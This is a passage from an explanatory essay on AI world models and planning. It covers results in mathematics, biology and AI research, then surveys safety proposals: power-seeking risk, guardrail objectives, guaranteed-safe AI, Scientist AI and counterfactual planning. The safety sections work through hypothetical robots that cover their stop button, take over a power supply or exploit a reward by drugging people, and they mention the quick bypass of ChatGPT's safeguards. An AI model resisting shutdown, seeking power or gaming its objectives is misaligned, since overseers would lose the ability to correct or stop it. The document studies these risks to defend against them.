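
Fei-Fei Li thinks spatial intelligence matters for ideas as well as robots. In a 2025 essay, she gave the example of James Watson and Francis Crick, who worked out the structure of DNA by fitting together a model of metal plates and wire. Her claim is narrower than LeCun's, since she accepts that language models are very good with concepts. A system could lack spatial intelligence and still be very good at work that doesn't use it.

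Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, named different gaps in early 2026. He said that AI systems couldn't keep learning after training, plan coherently over long periods or perform consistently across tasks. None of these is specifically about physics, though he also considers world models important and his company built Genie 3. In 2025 he predicted that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away".

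Both sides of this debate have money at stake. Goldman (2026) reports in *Why the AI field's biggest names are betting billions on 'world models'* that Li has raised roughly $1 billion for World Labs and LeCun about as much for AMI Labs. Google sells language models and develops world models, so Hassabis has less reason to favour either. OpenAI and Anthropic, which produced most of the evidence on the other side, mainly sell language models.

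### Proofs about waves and fluids

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October 2026, announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Waves can focus sharply, as when ripples converge on the middle of a cup and form a tall peak for an instant. The conjecture says that such extreme focusing is always brief, so the wave is much less concentrated at a typical moment.

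Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's model proved the result in every dimension on 18 October, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. By the next day there was also a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle in every direction. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case of that conjecture only in 2025.

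Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that in September, OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents to show that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". This means a flow that starts out smooth can reach a point where the equations break down.

AI solved one of the most famous problems about fluids in a year when video generators still couldn't reliably predict what a row of dominoes would do. The two tasks have little in common, because a proof only has to establish what follows from the equations. To predict whether a particular cup will spill, a robot needs to estimate how full it is, how firmly the gripper is holding it and whether the wrist motor is about to jerk.

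Li could object that these systems borrowed their spatial intuition, since they learned geometry from text by people who grew up handling objects and might never have invented it otherwise. That may well be true, but it would show only that the people who invented geometry needed physical experience, not that every system that learns from their writing needs it too.

### Exact rules and cheap checks

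Mathematics suits AI partly because failed attempts cost little. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them in October. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which they very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000, and 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three of the other proofs or Lean-checked papers, and 14 more needed repairs, which is normal for new mathematics.

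The model produced nothing publishable on about nine in ten problems, but this hardly mattered because the attempts cost relatively little. Some searches cost far more. OpenAI put the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

OpenAI's summary of a March 2026 conversation between the mathematician Terence Tao and Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, also links AI's usefulness in mathematics to strong verification. They thought frontier research still depended on human judgment. That view is harder to defend after the proofs of September and October, although people still chose the problems.

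Software has the same advantages, because an agent can run a program instead of predicting what it will do. In November, OpenAI reported on its *Research* page that an automated system had found, confirmed and written patches for 948 security flaws in Linux. Each flaw would have let someone with limited access to a computer take control of it. The system could test its guesses on a copy of Linux that behaves exactly like the original, whereas a robot working in a kitchen has no exact copy of the kitchen to test its guesses on.

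### AI that does AI research

The largest AI companies now use their models to build the next ones. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 90% of its code (The Decoder, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*). In September 2026, Anthropic proposed ways to track how much of its research is done by AI, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

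IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records and had Claude rate how much of the work AI did. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general request while people supervised. Claude didn't yet do any of the work completely on its own.

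Research also requires judgment about what to try next. Anthropic tested this at difficult points in real research sessions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Claude's choice of next step held up against the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing well requires comparing what different experiments would reveal, which is counterfactual planning in the broad sense. Claude can apparently do this for software experiments without being able to do it for physical objects such as cups.

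METR studied Anthropic from August to October 2026 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. But AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

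### When only an experiment can tell

Protein design is a good test of how far this success extends beyond mathematics and code, because a protein either sticks to its target or doesn't. OpenAI's November 2026 paper *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes general-purpose models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code.

In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to stick to five targets. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) stuck to their targets, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had reported 19%, though in a different experiment. GPT-6 models did better when they started with proteins that already worked. They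 redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins), and 70% of the 182 new versions stuck to their targets.

These results are impressive for a model that wasn't built for biology. If each design has an independent 10.9% chance of working, a batch of 26 has a 95% chance of including at least one that works, but only laboratory tests can identify which.

About one attempt in ten succeeded in both the mathematics and the first protein experiment, but the cost of checking can make the same success rate either cheap or ruinous. On average,

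cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

Suppose that an attempt costs $500. The table compares an answer that a computer can check for almost nothing with a design that needs a $100,000 experiment (these costs are only illustrative):

| How often attempts succeed | Computer check | $100,000 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5,000 | $1,005,000 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $201,000 |

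Better prediction saves $4,000 per success in the first case and about $800,000 in the second. A physical world model is therefore most valuable where tests are expensive, slow or dangerous. Better prediction has already helped protein design, where early projects screened at least 10,000 designs to find ones that bound their target, while recent methods need only tens or hundreds.

AI can also produce ideas much faster than people can test them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) reports that thousands of agents analysed data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. The agents suggested biological mechanisms that might explain the effects of disrupting certain genes, and left these suggestions for scientists to test.

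As AI makes the earlier stages of research easier, testing is likely to become the bottleneck. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (December 2025) reported that AI's gains had come more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology depends on laboratory work.

The time experiments take limits how much time faster thinking can save. If a project takes 40 weeks of thinking and 60 weeks of experiments, an AI that thinks instantly still needs 60 weeks. If it could also predict the results of two-thirds of the experiments well enough to skip them, the project would take 20 weeks.

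A system can also direct experiments without predicting their results very well. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. Only two of the 480 plates of experiments that GPT-5 designed had fundamental flaws. One of its findings was that a cheap ingredient had an unexpectedly large effect on the yield. GPT-5 didn't need to foresee that, because it could run many small experiments and learn from the results. The same approach wouldn't work for choosing where to put a bridge, because nobody can build many bridges to compare the sites.

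In manufacturing, engineers can often give AI a ready-made physical model. OpenAI's tools now help them with computer-aided design, circuit boards and simulation. An agent that can use a good simulator doesn't need its own understanding of how metal bends. But nobody has a complete simulator for some of the most useful machines. LeCun mentions the Airbus A380, which he says has 25,000 sensors that take thousands of readings a second. He wants world models to learn how such systems behave directly from their data. This is a stronger commercial case for his approach than household tasks such as clearing the dinner table.

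The gap is most obvious in manual work, since robots still struggle when someone moves an object such as a mug. An AI could make discoveries without hands by telling a human technician what to do, but it would have to wait for the technician to do it.

### Could AI build the missing model?

If physical prediction does become the bottleneck, AI systems that do research might solve the problem themselves. Building a world model mostly involves writing code, training networks and interpreting the results, the kind of work Claude increasingly leads at Anthropic. In that case, AI would become superhuman before it had a rich physical world model, and would then build one.

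Better code can't make up for missing data, though. No researcher, however intelligent, could tell worlds A and B apart using only ordinary records of what happened. A physical world model also has to learn the effects of actions, and people have recorded far fewer of those effects than they have written sentences.

Buying more robots could probably solve this for many physical skills. The planner built by He and colleagues needed 10,000 practice episodes, which would take one robot arm more than a month but a hundred arms less than nine hours.

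Some physical knowledge takes time to acquire, no matter how many robots or laboratories are available. A company that wants to know whether a drug causes harm after ten years can't find out in a month by giving it to 120 times as many people. AI might find an early warning sign, such as a change in the blood, but someone would have to check that the sign predicts the harm.

Anthropic has described a scenario of full self-improvement in which computing power is the only limit on progress. That seems possible for abilities that a computer can check, such as proving theorems and writing software. For physical abilities, progress would also depend on access to robots and laboratories and on the time physical experiments take. Computing power depends on chip factories, which are among the most demanding physical environments people have built.

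The reply is therefore plausible but unproven. AI now helps speed up research, but no AI system has independently built a world model that meets the eight requirements of a kitchen robot. If a language model did build one, LeCun would be right that AI needed a world model to handle the physical world, but wrong to advise people interested in human-level AI not to work on language models, because a language model would have built that world model first.

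### What counts as general intelligence

People who disagree about whether AI needs a physical world model often have different goals in mind. The table compares four:

| Standard | Does it require a rich physical world model? |
|---|---|
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Only if enough of the work is physical |
| Having all the cognitive abilities that people have (Hassabis) | Yes, or something that gives equally good predictions |
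| Doing new tasks with little or no training (LeCun) | For new physical tasks, probably |
| Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen (Steve Wozniak) | Probably, unless a great deal of robot experience is enough |

The economic standard depends on the word "most". A system that outperforms people at everything except physical work meets the standard if physical work earns 40% of wages, but not if it earns 60%. That share could also change as AI improves. If AI makes legal advice almost free but not plumbing, plumbing will account for a larger share of spending, and the same system could cover less of the economy.

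Hassabis's cognitive standard includes reasoning about the physical world. Judging whether a sofa will fit through a door and foreseeing that a sharp turn will spill the coffee are both cognitive abilities, and a completely paralysed person can do both. A system that can't would fall short of the standard even if it never had to move anything.

LeCun doesn't use the phrase "artificial general intelligence". He says it makes no sense because human intelligence is highly specialised, but he has no doubt that machines will eventually surpass people. By his own standard, GPT-6.2 Astra's results are mixed. Its perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows the sort of quick adaptation he describes, but it is much less reliable when it controls a simulated humanoid.

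Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed the strictest physical test, in which a robot must enter an unfamiliar house, find the coffee machine, the coffee and a mug, and make a cup. Most adults would pass, but no public demonstration shows a robot that could do this reliably whatever the house. Many people with severe disabilities would also fail, so the test is better suited to measuring what robots can do than to measuring intelligence.

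An AI system can be superhuman without meeting any of these standards, because it only has to be better than the best people at something. AI is already superhuman at parts of mathematics without a rich physical world model, and it could plausibly become superhuman at most software and AI research. It is much harder to see how AI could surpass people at everything they do without learning to predict the physical world, whether people build in that ability or the AI does so itself.

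## What would better world models and planners mean for safety?

The same abilities that help a machine prevent accidents can create a danger that simpler machines don't pose. A robot that can predict that an action would burn someone can avoid that action. But if it can also predict that its owner is about to switch it off, and that it will then fail at its task, it has a reason to try to stop the owner.

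### Why a good planner might seek power

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers the most extreme form of this danger, in which AI systems permanently take control from people. He focuses on systems with three properties.

*Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. This affects how much harm a system could do, because people could probably stop a power-seeking system that was bad at all of these.

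*Agentic planning* means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. MuZero counts as an agentic planner because it uses its model to search for winning moves. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't count, unless it chooses its words to promote some objective.

*Strategic awareness* means planning with a model that can make reasonably accurate predictions about the effects of gaining and keeping power. It allows a planner to discover that power is useful. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo lacks it because its model covers only the board. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

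Power helps with nearly any objective. A robot can't deliver coffee after someone has switched it off, so even a harmless task gives a strategically aware planner some reason to resist. Carlsmith contrasts such a planner with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't work against the people cleaning it. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to over 10%. He calls the original estimate subjective and highly unstable.

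Carlsmith thought the AI systems that existed when he was writing lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. We can no longer safely assume this, because language models now plan well in unfamiliar games and can explain why an AI might resist being shut down. To be strategically aware, they would also have to use that knowledge in their own planning.

Being bad at physical prediction would make an AI only a little safer. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out that the leader of an organisation can now do the whole job remotely. An AI that couldn't lift a cup could still pay people to work for it, influence political leaders or hack into infrastructure.

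### Limits that training can't change

LeCun's solution is to build safety limits into the planner. LeCun (2023) calls these limits guardrail objectives and defines them as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The planner looks for the actions with the lowest total cost:

total cost = task cost of the final state + guardrail costs of the states along the way

Suppose a robot has to carry a pan of hot oil to the cooker while a toddler plays on the floor. Two routes have the same task cost because both end with the pan on the cooker, but one passes over the toddler's head. A planner that checked only the final state would rate them equally. The planner described in *World Models* also applies guardrail costs to the predicted states along the way, so it can reject the dangerous route before the robot moves.

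A policy has to learn from examples to keep hot oil away from children, and it may not apply what it learned in a new kitchen. A guardrail, which is a constraint in the cost module, applies in every kitchen, provided the world model correctly predicts where the pan will go. Meta AI says that the part of the module containing these constraints is hard-wired, so training can't weaken it. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that people will still be in charge of AI systems that are better than they are at research, and will tell them what to work on.

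Deciding what to hard-wire is difficult. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steve Byrnes examines the drives that LeCun suggests in his 2022 paper. One is hunger, which for a robot means a low battery. If the robot predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to take control of the power supply.

Other drives are meant to make the robot kind, for example by rewarding it when people nearby are joyful or praise it. Byrnes imagines engineers training a network to score video frames for these qualities and then freezing the network. A robot that strapped people to beds and kept them on heroin drips, so that they thanked it constantly, might receive the highest score. A planner would search for loopholes like this, just as planners exploit errors in their world models. LeCun's paper also says that nothing outside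 the system should be able to modify these drives, which would make such a mistake hard to correct.

Byrnes is guessing at details the paper leaves open, and his objection is weaker against narrow limits. "Keep hot oil a metre away from people" is much easier to code than "be kind". Guardrails like this look practical for a kitchen robot, but they wouldn't cover hacking or persuasion, which matter more in Carlsmith's scenario. LeCun's April 2026 slides show robots planning with world models but include no tests of the guardrails.

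### Proofs of safety

A guardrail steers the planner away from danger, but it doesn't tell anyone how safe the robot is. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of dangerous systems to provide a guarantee with a number attached. This requires three things:

- a world model, which has to cover every effect of the AI system that matters for safety
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
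- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it won't

For the hot oil, the specification might require the chance of burning anyone to be below one in a million per trip. The verifier would have to prove that the robot's control software meets this limit under the model's assumptions about pans, oil and people. Nobody would need to understand how the software works, as long as the proof was valid.

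Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide this much confidence. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. The paper also cites civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a better theoretical understanding later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

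People are particularly hard to model. One solution is for the model to allow for everything a person might do, rather than predict what they will do. Suppose a toddler can move at one metre per second in any direction, and the robot needs three seconds to put the pan down safely. If the robot starts putting the pan down whenever the toddler comes within three metres, the toddler can't reach it before the pan is down. The guarantee is strong, but most kitchens are so small that the robot would be useless whenever a toddler was in the room.

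The paper also ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. Black-box simulators that learn from data, probably including Dreamer and V-JEPA 2, rank near the bottom, below models that experts can read and check. Language models can now write readable world models for simple games and produce mathematical proofs that a computer can check, so using readable, checkable models looks much more practical for software than it did in 2024.

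The physical world is harder. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple used to lead. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme originally aimed to show that the most advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA has since dropped its original machine-learning plans for the programme and shifted the focus of its applications from physical systems to cybersecurity. It is putting more effort into the underlying tools, which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes as a language and platform for maintaining formal world models and checking proofs.

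Other researchers hope agents can learn models suitable for proofs. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites methods that measure how much error a learned model introduces by simplifying its environment, and others that guarantee safe improvements to a policy. These methods are useful components, but a kitchen robot would need the whole system.

### Predicting without acting

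Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, has also proposed *Scientist AI*, which would have a world model but no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues describe a system with two parts, one that generates theories to explain the data and another that uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer or event.

Considering several theories helps prevent overconfidence. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the robot's gripper is sound, in which case it drops the pan on 0.1% of trips, and a 10% chance that a part is worn, in which case it drops the pan on 30%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%. A system that considered only the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.1%.

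Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. An agent would propose an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and the agent could go ahead only if the risks were below limits that people had set. A prediction can itself influence events, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking Scientist AI what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence.

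A generally capable agent has to learn how its environment works, but Bengio is betting that a system can understand the world without becoming an agent. Carlsmith notes that a system restricted to answering questions could still be an agentic planner if it chose its answers for their effects. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose a training objective whose single best solution is to give the correct probabilities. More computing power should bring the system closer to that solution. Current AI systems, by contrast, can become more deceptive with more training, according to evidence they cite.

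People could still turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal, carrying out that action and reporting the result. Bengio and colleagues say that preventing this will take security measures and laws as well as technical safeguards.

Bengio helped create the nonprofit LawZero to develop the idea. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying he is now "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. In July, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a paper with a mathematical safety case for an honest predictor that pursues no goals of its own. A real system would still have to satisfy the assumptions behind the mathematics, and training usually only approximates the best solution.

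### An agent that ignores its off switch

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) has an agent plan with a deliberately inaccurate world model. The agent finds the best action in the modeled world, then takes that action in the real one.

Suppose a robot can deliver 100 cups of coffee a day. It predicts a 10% chance that someone will press its stop button at midday, which would cost it 50 deliveries. Covering the button would take as long as one delivery. The table shows how many deliveries the robot expects to make:

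| Robot's choice | Accurate model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 95 | 100 |
| Cover the button | 99 | 99 |

With an accurate model, the robot does better by covering the button. In the altered model, people can still press the button but nothing happens, so covering it wastes time. The real button still works because it triggers a separate mechanism that overrides the planner.

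Holtman uses the same method for a terminal that lets people correct an agent's goal. An agent that earns 10 points for making paperclips could score far more by typing in a new goal worth 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points. In the altered model, later changes at the terminal don't affect the agent's score, so it has no direct reason to make them. Holtman simulated an agent with equivalent behaviour in earlier work.

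The design doesn't remove indirect reasons to interfere. An agent might take the terminal apart for scrap metal, or block the stop button before threatening people because it predicts the threats will then work better. It might also build a second AI to help it, and that AI probably wouldn't have a stop button. Holtman calls stopping such helpers an unsolved problem and recommends using several safeguards together.

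A robot that never expects to stop won't prepare to stop, so it could be holding hot oil over a toddler when someone presses the shutdown button. Holtman mentions that a more advanced design could follow a prepared shutdown routine. The method also needs a world model that engineers can find and edit, and the Sokoban network that learned to plan without an explicit model has no obvious place to make that edit.

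### When the model or the rules are wrong

All these proposals can fail if the model doesn't match the world or the specification doesn't capture what people want. A proof that the robot will never burn a toddler doesn't guarantee the toddler's safety if the model assumes that toddlers stay on the floor and the toddler climbs onto a chair. If the specification covers only burns, the robot could satisfy it and still leave oil on the floor for someone to slip on.

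Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that is certain to be safe in the model will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

where n is the number of steps. Over the 36,000 steps in an hour of cooking, an ε of one in a million lowers the guarantee from 100% to about 96.5%. To guarantee 99%, ε would have to be below about one in 3.6 million.

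Someone also has to estimate ε, which still requires testing. An estimate from ordinary use could be far too low, because a planner may favor plans that lead to situations where the model is wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) adds that accurate predictions aren't enough to make a system safe. Errors can also come from its sensors, its memory, or how it scores outcomes and carries out plans.

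Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans against humanity would need to predict the world well, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. Finally, they say that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They make a similar argument about specifications, which is that most other approaches also have to define what an AI should aim for. AI could help by finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict.

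The point about explicit assumptions is convincing, because assumptions are easier to check once they are written down. The argument from dangerous AI is weaker, because an AI needs accurate predictions only for the plan it chooses, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong.

The proposals are most convincing for narrow tasks. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, which would be valuable and wouldn't require a general definition of harm.

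### Who was responsible?

Strict counterfactuals could help to assign responsibility after an accident. Suppose a robot burns someone after its manufacturer programmed it to take the quick route and its owner ignored a warning about a worn motor. Investigators could work out what would have happened if each decision had been different. If the slow route would have prevented the burn but a new motor wouldn't have, the manufacturer's decision made the difference and the owner's didn't. This test fails if each of two causes was enough to produce the burn, because removing only one wouldn't have prevented it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite formal definitions of causation and harm that investigators might use, but warn that neither concept is easy to formalise in general. Ordinary records often can't settle a counterfactual, so manufacturers would need to log details such as the forces on each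 motor, or keep a simulator accurate enough to replay the accident. A court would still have to decide what the manufacturer and the owner should have done.
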